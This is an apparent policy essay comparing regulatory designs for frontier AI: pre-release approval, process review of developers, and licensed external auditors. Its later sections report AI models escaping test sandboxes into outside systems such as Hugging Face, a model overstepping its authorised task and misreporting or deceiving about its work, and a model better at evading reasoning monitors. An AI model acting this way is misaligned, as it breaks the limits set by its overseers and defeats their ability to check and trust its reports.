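The FDA can pool reports from thousands of patients because a drug is the same molecule for everyone who takes it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI models are not fixed in this way. Further training can change how a model behaves, and so can the software that a customer builds around it. It is hard to say when such changes make a new product that needs a new approval, or whether the agency can learn anything about one version from a fault in another.

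A regulator could approve a model together with its safeguards and stated uses. It could then reasonably have approved Fable 5 and refused Mythos 5, or the reverse, although they shared one underlying model. It could require a new approval when a model is materially more capable than anything the developer has deployed before, or ships with materially weaker safeguards. Anthropic proposes these same triggers for new public reports.

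This works for models on the developer's own servers. If the weights are published, anyone can remove the safeguards, so the agency would have to judge everything that skilled outsiders might turn the model into. It would probably refuse more of those releases, and it may be right to.

### Harms without known odds

Drug regulators mostly know what can go wrong. Liver damage from medicines has a long research literature, and a large trial can show roughly how often a new drug causes it. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI-assisted epidemic. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainties without them, and Carpenter and Ezell think much of the danger from frontier AI is of the second kind, or worse, because nobody has yet imagined some of the harms. They consider this perhaps the most important obstacle to an FDA for AI. As a warning, they cite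 the stress tests of mortgage finance before the 2008 crash, which didn't include a bad enough fall in house prices.

An agency can decide without probabilities by setting limits on abilities, for instance by refusing general release to any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. Salvador mentions another approach, taken from safety engineering, which is to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable once it is below a clearly unacceptable level. The developer and the White House are also as ignorant of the odds as an agency would be. The objection is a good reason to distrust anyone's confidence about a borderline model, but not for leaving the decision with the company that profits from release.

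But it is a reason not to expect FDA-like precision soon. The FDA itself started with much less. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect medicines and remove them once they were on sale. In 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a chemical used as antifreeze killed more than 100 people, companies had to start showing that new drugs were safe. Proof of effectiveness became compulsory in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators might also start with light rules and learn from experience. They concede that the worst AI harms might leave no one in a good position to apply the lesson.

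### Blame, queues and the "DMV for AI"

Officials get more blame for harm they allowed than for benefits they delayed. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could not find one congressional investigation into a failure to approve a drug, whereas hearings about approvals were too many to count. People injured by a bad drug are usually easier to identify than people who would have lived if a good drug had arrived a year earlier. An AI agency under the same pressure would block many safe releases to avoid approving one dangerous one.

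That pressure to refuse is real, but it can be weaker or even reversed. AIDS patients knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for, and their 1988 protest at the FDA's headquarters made the delay visible. AI developers are rich, well connected and quick to complain, and when the government took Fable 5 offline, its users noticed at once. Agencies also lean towards approval when they are too close to the industry they regulate. For example, the FAA granted Boeing an exemption from one requirement while certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed. An AI agency in Washington in 2026, under a president anxious about losing to China, might well have faced more pressure to approve than to refuse.

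The law's default rule also affects whether a regulator errs toward blocking models or releasing them, though no default removes the bias. If a model can't ship until the agency approves it, doing nothing is the safe choice for an official. Under Anthropic's framework, a model ships unless the agency acts, so an overworked or timid agency would fail to stop some dangerous models.

David Sacks calls the idea a "DMV for AI", after the Departments of Motor Vehicles where Americans queue for driving licences. Sexton partly concedes the point. Developers release models every few months, while agencies can take years, and the FDA approved one sunscreen ingredient only in June 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia. But a DMV serves millions of drivers, while this agency would review a few dozen models a year at most if the thresholds worked. Much of the delay in drug approval also comes from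 human trials. SecureBio finished its report 18 days after receiving GPT-6.2 Astra. A queue is more likely if the agency has too few testers.

### The agency that exists

CAISI has very few staff. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, according to a November 2026 Associated Press report carried in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Sexton gives $15 million. Either figure is less than the cost of many single training runs, though CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. By comparison, Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners across the government's agencies.

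Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. An early draft of the Great American AI Act, a House proposal, included the same request, and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, also made it in a paper that Salvador co-wrote. That would be seven to ten times the present budget, but only a tenth of what a developer must spend on AI research each year to meet Anthropic's $1 billion threshold.

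Keeping a director may be harder than finding money. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, and replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a department official who said the department had decided on a different course while Burns was still completing the formalities; the Associated Press says the department fired him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent institute, became acting director, and by November CAISI still had no permanent director.

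The unit has moved closer to the president. In June, after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised the matter in a letter to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). By October the administration planned to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Some observers told the Associated Press that being near the president could bring it more attention and money. Others feared that officials would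 soften its findings to suit the industry.

### Capture from below and from above

Incumbents can gain from an approval regime without bribing or pressuring anyone. A company that has taken ten models through review knows what the agency expects, and the agency knows the company. A newcomer has neither advantage. Carpenter has called a similar pattern in drug approval "protection without capture". So Sacks's charge that Amodei's plan amounts to regulatory capture doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith.

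Anthropic would protect small companies by entirely exempting those below a revenue and spending threshold, and this should work. But a start-up that spends $900 million a year on research and has little revenue could then train a model as dangerous as any of Anthropic's and fall outside the law. Every exemption of this kind protects competition by leaving some developers uncovered. A threshold based on what the model can do, which Anthropic suggests for later, would bring small developers back under the law.

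Capture by the president is harder to guard against, and CAISI's experience over the year shows how easily it can happen to a small unit with no statute of its own. Sexton admits that giving the decision to the executive branch invites more interventions like the Fable order, but replies that the White House already has this power in practice. That is fair, but a statute could still make interference harder by requiring published reasons, fixed evidence and equal treatment of equally capable models. Anthropic's framework includes an equal-treatment rule, with fast review by a court.

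Lawmakers might also want to protect the agency's head from dismissal, but the Supreme Court has made that difficult. In *Seila Law* (2020), it held that Congress could not shield the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from removal by the president. Multi-member boards had firmer protection under a 1935 precedent, which the Court has been narrowing. Having one accountable head is much of this design's appeal, but it also makes the agency the kind a president can most easily control.

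### What the courts would allow

An agency can't build a licensing system from its general powers alone. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress for regulation of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reading. Congress would have to specify which models the law covers, what the agency must find before it refuses to approve one, and how the agency may change the threshold as the technology develops. Vague wording is the most likely to fail in court, though it is tempting in a field that changes every few months.

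A power to block releases could also conflict with the First Amendment. Federal appeals courts held in the encryption cases of the 1990s and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that software source code can be protected speech, and American courts are especially reluctant to uphold rules that require official permission before someone speaks. It is less clear that model weights are protected, since nobody reads them to learn what the developer thinks. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted limits on code that were aimed at what the code does. A court applying that reasoning might well uphold a rule about hacking ability or pathogen design, but would be very unlikely to uphold one about a chatbot's opinions.

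Procedure would matter too. When states still licensed films, the Supreme Court ruled in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that the censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly to defend a ban, and carry the burden of proof. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue, with emergency measures that lapse unless a judge confirms them, closely resembles these rules. It might keep the law from being struck down, even though it looks like a concession to industry. But judges would then make the hardest technical decisions, sometimes on classified evidence that the developer could not fully see.

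### China's approval before launch

China already requires something close to state approval for public AI services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs the system. The filing is not formally a licence, but providers wait for it to be accepted before a general launch. Baidu had been testing its Ernie Bot with a limited group since March 2023, and opened it to everyone on 31 August, once it had clearance.

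The provider produces the evidence, much as a drug company does. Under a technical standard of February 2024, it must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw samples from it. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The 5 per cent limit is unusual because it penalises excessive caution, although in the model's answers and not in the regulator's decisions.

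The administration publishes lists of services that have completed the process. It counted 302 at the end of 2024, including 238 that filed that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. A state body can evidently process hundreds of AI services without stopping an industry, which weakens the claim that approval before launch is unworkable.

But it is a limited test of the American proposals. The standard mostly covers what a chatbot says, and the first category on its list of risks is content that violates "core socialist values". It has little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its developer's control. The Measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can run its most capable system internally without filing.

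## The case for reviewing the developer's process instead of each model

A single regulator has to assess how dangerous each model is. Under process-based review, the reviewer assesses whether the developer has a reliable process for finding and limiting danger in the models it builds. The developer writes down which tests it will run and when, what results would stop a release, who inside the company can stop it, how it protects the weights, and how it monitors a model after launch. The reviewer reads the plan, interviews staff, checks the records of past decisions, and either accepts the procedures or demands changes. Once they are accepted, the developer applies them to each model and releases it without seeking further approval. The reviewer returns at intervals and after accidents. If the developer breaks its own rules, the reviewer can fine it or withdraw acceptance of its procedures.

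Scholars call process-based review "management-based regulation." Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, who set out the theory in 2003, thought it suited industries where firms differ too much for one technical rule and the government cannot easily measure the harm it wants to prevent. American meat plants, for example, must identify where contamination could enter production and write a plan to control it at each point. Frontier AI fits both conditions quite well. Developers know far more about their systems than officials do, and nobody can measure a model's danger as directly as a laboratory counts bacteria.

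### How strong the review can be

The weakest form of process review, used in California's SB 53, only requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Officials can punish a developer for breaking its published promises, but they can do little if those promises were too weak.

In a stronger version, the regulator still does not review individual models, but a developer cannot release a model until the regulator has accepted its framework. The regulator could reject a framework in which no test result would stop a launch, or in which the sales department can overrule the safety staff.

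The strictest version adds a safety case for each major system. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in the North Sea in 1988, Britain required the operator of every offshore installation to write one, and work cannot start until the regulator accepts it. Nuclear plants need them too. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed extending the practice to frontier training runs. Before starting a run, the developer would argue that it is acceptably safe. Regulators might later authorise deployment as well.

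Some developers already write safety cases for their own use. Google DeepMind reviews one before externally launching a model that has reached certain capability levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extended this review to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

A regulator that reviewed every safety case would come close to approving models one by one. But the developer would choose how to argue that its model is safe, and the reviewer would look for flaws in the argument, whereas an FDA-style agency largely decides in advance what counts as proof. Safety cases suit a field in which nobody is sure which tests to require, but the reviewers need to be nearly as expert as the people who wrote the case.

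### Why regulate the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the fullest argument for regulating developers instead of models. It starts from a problem that Carpenter and Ezell raised about an FDA for AI. Models keep changing, so it is hard to say when one is new. A strict legal definition of a new model would cover every small adjustment, while a loose one could miss important changes. The systems people use also combine several models, so no single model is the obvious thing to regulate.

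Their next premise is that technical thresholds go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability by computing for longer while it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. The operations are also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run halfway through, and states could count the operations differently in these cases.

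Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if lawmakers named the dangerous abilities directly, a developer would have a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring the developer under the law.

They also argue that some of the danger lies outside any single model. A foreign government could steal an algorithm and build its own system with it. A company could hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee meant to stop a bad release. Two models can also be dangerous together, such as a skilled agent with no secret knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. The risk from internal use likewise depends on what else the company connects the model to.

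Companies change more slowly than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, and they estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. They compare these firms with banks, where a process failure can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does later.

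The argument is persuasive about whom the law should cover, but it doesn't settle who should decide on a release. Someone could accept every premise and still want an agency to approve each launch. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim to settle this question. They describe possible duties ranging from disclosure to oversight as intensive as a nuclear plant's, and say they may disagree with each other about the details.

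Reviewing the developer's process does not entirely remove the problem of defining a new model. A covered developer might have to disclose, between its regular reports, any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, so somebody must judge what is substantial. But a mistake in that judgment would delay one disclosure, while a badly drawn definition of a model could leave a dangerous system outside the law altogether.

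Two objections concern coverage. First, a developer might split itself into subsidiaries that each spend less than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already disregard such arrangements in banking and bankruptcy, and that with so few firms involved, the trick would be obvious. Second, dangerous abilities might spread to small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their answer to this is weaker. If it happened, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but not enough.

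Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy reach a similar position in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* because the tests are weak. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi advised the government's standards institute on AI. They observe that models outgrow the standard tests, that testers often leave out how uncertain their results are, and that a certified system may have changed by the following week. They would therefore certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and state that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.

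This is a good reason not to treat one test result as a lasting guarantee, but a weaker reason to trust the process, since a safety process consists mostly of running tests and acting on the results. If the tests miss a danger, a developer can follow its procedures perfectly and still miss it. Continuous monitoring does help with problems that appear only in use.

### What the law requires now

Three American states have passed framework laws. California's took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), so a developer could hardly avoid all three.

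The Illinois framework must cover risk assessment, the developer's procedure for approving deployments, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Most of these duties start in 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists January 2027 as the start date for the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit.

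| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, by type of harm |
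| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it |

The New York legislature's original bill would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban.

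The European Union comes closest to process review that a regulator can enforce. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

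A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into procedures. A developer that signs it writes a safety and security framework and gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it. The developer may proceed with a model only if it considers the risks acceptable, and it must explain why in a report on that model. The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

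In the EU, the developer runs this process itself and does not need the Commission's permission to launch a model. The Commission's powers apply after launch. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, fine the developer, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

### The European inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of these powers concerns models that had not yet reached the market. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported three incidents in which Claude entered other organisations' systems. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* attributes the Claude incidents to a mistake at Irregular, a testing partner that had left the model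 connected to the real internet.

In October the AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on November 24. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. By early December the Commission had not announced any proceedings or fines.

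The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts some research done before a product goes on sale. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market. Courts have not ruled on that reading. The case still gives some support to process review, because the suspected fault is a poor assessment of risk during internal research, and a body that ruled only on releases would have had no release to review.

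### OpenAI's own gate

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised task and on telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model sometimes carried on without asking permission and turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing the Wall Street Journal, also mentions problems with deception. The model was, however, less likely than earlier ones to give up before finishing a task. Jain described a trade-off between giving up too early and overstepping, since an agent that persists through obstacles is more likely to go beyond its instructions.

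OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the process behind its deployment decisions. A model moves from research to employees and then to outside users, and needs a safety review before each step. An internal advisory group, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, may examine the conclusions. OpenAI tightened this process after the Hugging Face break-in and now trains frontier models without live internet access.

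This is good evidence that an internal gate can stop a commercially important model. No agency or court had ordered OpenAI to hold it back, and the company was in a close race with Anthropic. The staff who stopped it also had access to the model, its training records and its earlier versions, access that few outside reviewers would get.

It is harder to tell how high the bar was. Bloomberg noted that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6.1 had failed partly on honest reporting. The newer model may well have improved on GPT-6.1 and earned its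 release, but Jain's statement gave no score that a model had to reach, so an outsider can't rule out that OpenAI relaxed the standard.

A regulator might not be able to enforce the rule that stopped GPT-6.1 either. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to match Californian and European requirements. The company's older Preparedness Framework still covers internal practices that go beyond the law, and the two frameworks can define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document. Publishing only what the law demands is understandable, but a reviewer who holds a company to its legal framework may never examine the rules that matter most inside the company.

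### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Seven months before OpenAI held back its model, Anthropic dropped the best-known commitment in any safety framework. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels in advance and tied each one to stronger safeguards, and the company would pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. The version of February 24, 2026, removed the commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the harder measures are now in the second group. In exchange, Anthropic promised public safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

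Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. The capability levels were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Governments had done less than the company had hoped. Some of the planned safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers, were ones no company could achieve alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

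The promise was never as firm as it looked. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that a footnote in earlier versions let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a level that triggered burdensome requirements, which is close to the perverse incentive Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company won't keep. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release an unacceptably risky model, and that the company largely evaluates its own work.

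Their defence of Anthropic's honesty is reasonable, but for anyone designing a regulator, the episode mainly shows how easily a developer can rewrite a voluntary framework when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic had already narrowed its security standard in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders, the same month it put that standard into effect. Its change log lists three further versions in the three months or so after the February rewrite. Most of those edits were small, and one strengthened outside review. Under a process accepted by a regulator, Anthropic would have needed someone else's approval for each important change.

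A written framework can also leave out the next danger. The February version removed earlier references to hacking, which had been under assessment but was never a formal category. Six weeks later Anthropic judged Mythos Preview's hacking ability too dangerous for a public release. That was a good decision, but it rested more on the company's own judgment than on any published trigger. Anthropic also put off training its next models in November, though no commitment required it to. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 was voluntary too. A regulator has to plan for managers who would decide differently.

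### Pre-Cert, Boeing and pollution plans

The nearest precedent for approving a software maker instead of its software is Pre-Cert, an American experiment. In 2017 the FDA chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Roche, from more than 100 applicants. The agency wanted to assess each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture". A company that did well could launch low-risk medical software without review and riskier software after a shorter review, while the agency tracked how the products performed in use.

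The FDA ended the Pre-Cert pilot in September 2022 and concluded that it could not run such a programme under existing law. It had no power to replace the product review that Congress required with an appraisal of the company, so it had to test the idea alongside an ordinary approval route. The nine companies sent too few suitable products through that route. Senators had questioned the legal basis as early as 2018. The pilot failed because the FDA lacked legal authority, and it did not show whether a good appraisal predicts a safe product.

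A narrower idea did become law in December 2022, when Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. A similar system could work for AI models. The regulator would examine a model's first release and approve a plan for updating it, and the developer would return only when an update went beyond that plan.

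Boeing's record is much more discouraging. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf. In 2009 Boeing joined an arrangement that let it choose and manage these employees itself. There were about 1,500 of them, and an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised the whole system. An FAA official told the New York Times that by 2018 Boeing was certifying 96% of its own work.

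The 737 MAX had a new flight-control program, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing told the FAA in its safety analysis that MCAS could move the tail's stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, but according to the Seattle Times the analysis still had the old figure. Faulty readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

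At Boeing, a small change late in development made the system much more dangerous, and the reviewer was relying on a document that described the earlier version. AI developers make changes of this kind all the time, so anyone designing process review for AI should take this case seriously. The Boeing employees in charge of the checks were also under strain. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure". Congress later required the FAA to approve each of these employees individually and limited what the agency can delegate on critical systems.

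Delegation alone didn't cause the crashes, and air travel had become extremely safe while the FAA relied on it. In 2019 the agency's acting head estimated that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. An AI regulator wouldn't need to spend that much because there are few developers, but it would also be tempted to delegate more work than it can supervise.

The best statistical evidence for process rules comes from factories. In the 1990s, 14 American states made plants that used toxic chemicals study their own production and plan how to pollute less. Massachusetts required plants to write the plan but not to carry it out. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear 2007) compared just over 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. Releases of toxic chemicals fell by about 30% more under the planning laws. The effect faded after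 about six years, perhaps because the plants had made the cheap improvements first.

RAND researchers found less favourable results in workplace safety. California requires employers to run a written injury-prevention programme. Injuries didn't noticeably fall at firms that inspectors cited merely for lacking the document. Inspectors seldom looked further, but when they did and cited a firm for failing to train workers or remove hazards, injuries there fell by more than 20% over the next two years.

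Planning rules can evidently change what firms do, but two differences limit how far this evidence applies to AI. First, Bennear could count pounds of chemicals and RAND could count injuries, but a regulator has no similar count for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Second, an average improvement is worth less when a single failure could cause most of the harm. Cutting pollution by 30% is a clear success, but a process that stopped 30% more of the catastrophic model releases would still let the rest through.

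### When a good process passes a bad model

The main objection to process review is that a developer can have excellent documents and still release a dangerous model. Safety cases have failed in this way. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Wrongly approving a developer's process can also do more damage than wrongly approving a single model, because every later model is released under the same flawed procedures.

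Supporters reply that the reviewer doesn't have to stop at the documents. It can pick a few releases without warning, rerun some of the tests and ask for the messages in which staff argued about the result. When the FAA audited 737 MAX production after a panel blew off a plane in January 2024, Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks. The finding was useful, but it came after the accident. For spot checks to prevent harm, some must come before launch, and the reviewer must be able to delay the model while it investigates. Outsiders can supply part of the expertise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes how OpenAI engaged four organisations in November to examine its training, safeguards and safety cases.

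Incident reports would show whether the process works in practice, and reports of near misses are the most useful. The Hugging Face break-in was not a catastrophe, but it exposed a weakness in how OpenAI contained its models. A reporting rule depends on the developer noticing the incident, though, and a model that hides what it is doing could get past the developer's process and also keep the incident from being reported. Reporting also can't prevent a disaster if no smaller incident comes first.

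Penalties have to be large enough that an honest delay costs less than a violation, and the American ones are far too small. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for Illinois's full duties, takes in about $58 million in six weeks. If a six-week delay cost it only a tenth of that, it would still lose more than the $3 million that Illinois can fine a repeat offender for a violation. The European maximum of 3% of turnover is about 11 days' revenue for a large company, which is more serious but still bearable.

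Suspending the developer's right to release models under its own procedures would hurt it much more. Each later model would then need individual approval, so a developer that cut corners on one launch would risk delaying all the others. The regulator would need enough staff to start reviewing each model immediately. Without that staff, a suspension would halt the company's releases, and officials would probably hesitate to impose one on a developer that millions of people and much of the government rely on.

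## The case for external audit by licensed or industry-funded bodies

A regulator that accepts a developer's procedures still needs people who can tell whether those procedures work, and the federal government employs very few of them. Supporters of external audit would have private organisations do this work, under one of two designs. In one, the government licenses several auditors, which compete for developers' business. In the other, the industry pays for a single standards body and a federal agency supervises it. A developer that finds a licensed auditor too strict can hire another, which it couldn't do with a single standards body. However, a bad method at the standards body would affect every frontier model in the country, rather than just one auditor's clients.

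### A market for regulators

The competitive design comes from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), she and Jack Clark proposed that governments make AI companies buy regulatory services from licensed private firms. Clark worked at OpenAI, which Hadfield advised, and he later co-founded Anthropic. Under their plan, the government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and the private regulators would work out how to achieve it. A regulator with better methods could supervise its clients at lower cost and win more of them. A regulator whose clients had too many accidents would lose its licence.

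Licensing private regulators works best when accidents are common enough to count. Accidents would expose a lax regulator of driverless cars within months, but a lax regulator of frontier models might look fine for years, until a catastrophe. Revoking its licence then would do little good. The government would therefore have to judge regulators of frontier models by the quality of their work rather than by counting accidents, and that takes much of the expertise it was hoping to buy from them.

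Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the argument for regulating AI companies instead of models, proposed a voluntary version of the scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government-authorised private bodies would certify developers that opted in, and a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Developers would lose this protection if the government revoked their certifier's licence, which would give them a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lenient. Ball has ties to OpenAI, which such bodies would inspect, and to Fathom, the nonprofit that has done most to turn the idea into legislation.

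Fathom (2026) argues for licensing competing private bodies, which it calls independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check whether developers meet a single public standard set by law. The statute would not specify testing methods, so IVOs could improve theirs as the science advances. The government could revoke the licence of any IVO whose work proved unreliable.

State legislatures took up the idea first. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 with Fathom's backing, would have let certified developers use their certificates as a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The bill failed. This defence was a lot to offer for certificates from organisations that did not yet exist, since an injured person could have lost a case because of an auditor's mistake.

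Connecticut chose to pilot outside verification. Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law, in 2026 despite the Computer & Communications Industry Association's request that he veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A pilot can show whether qualified auditors apply and what they charge, but it is unlikely to show whether they would catch a rare and severe danger. Illinois's law goes further by requiring yearly audits, though these check only whether a developer complies with its safeguards and do not affect whether it may release a model.

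### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed IVOs in Congress. On June 4, 2026, they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, which they later split so that each part could go to the right committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft would have had CAISI set up the licensing of IVOs, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Its safety provisions became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on July 23, which would give the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

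The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending during the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance; register with the Commerce Department |
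| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending during the past 36 months | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

The yearly audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework. The IVO assesses whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally. The IVO's assessment is much more useful, but only very large developers must undergo it. A company that spent $3 billion a year on AI for three years would fall below the $10 billion threshold.

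The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them, even as training becomes more efficient.

To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if, among other things, models the IVO has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This revocation rule applies Hadfield's idea of judging private regulators by results, and it gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems in writing.

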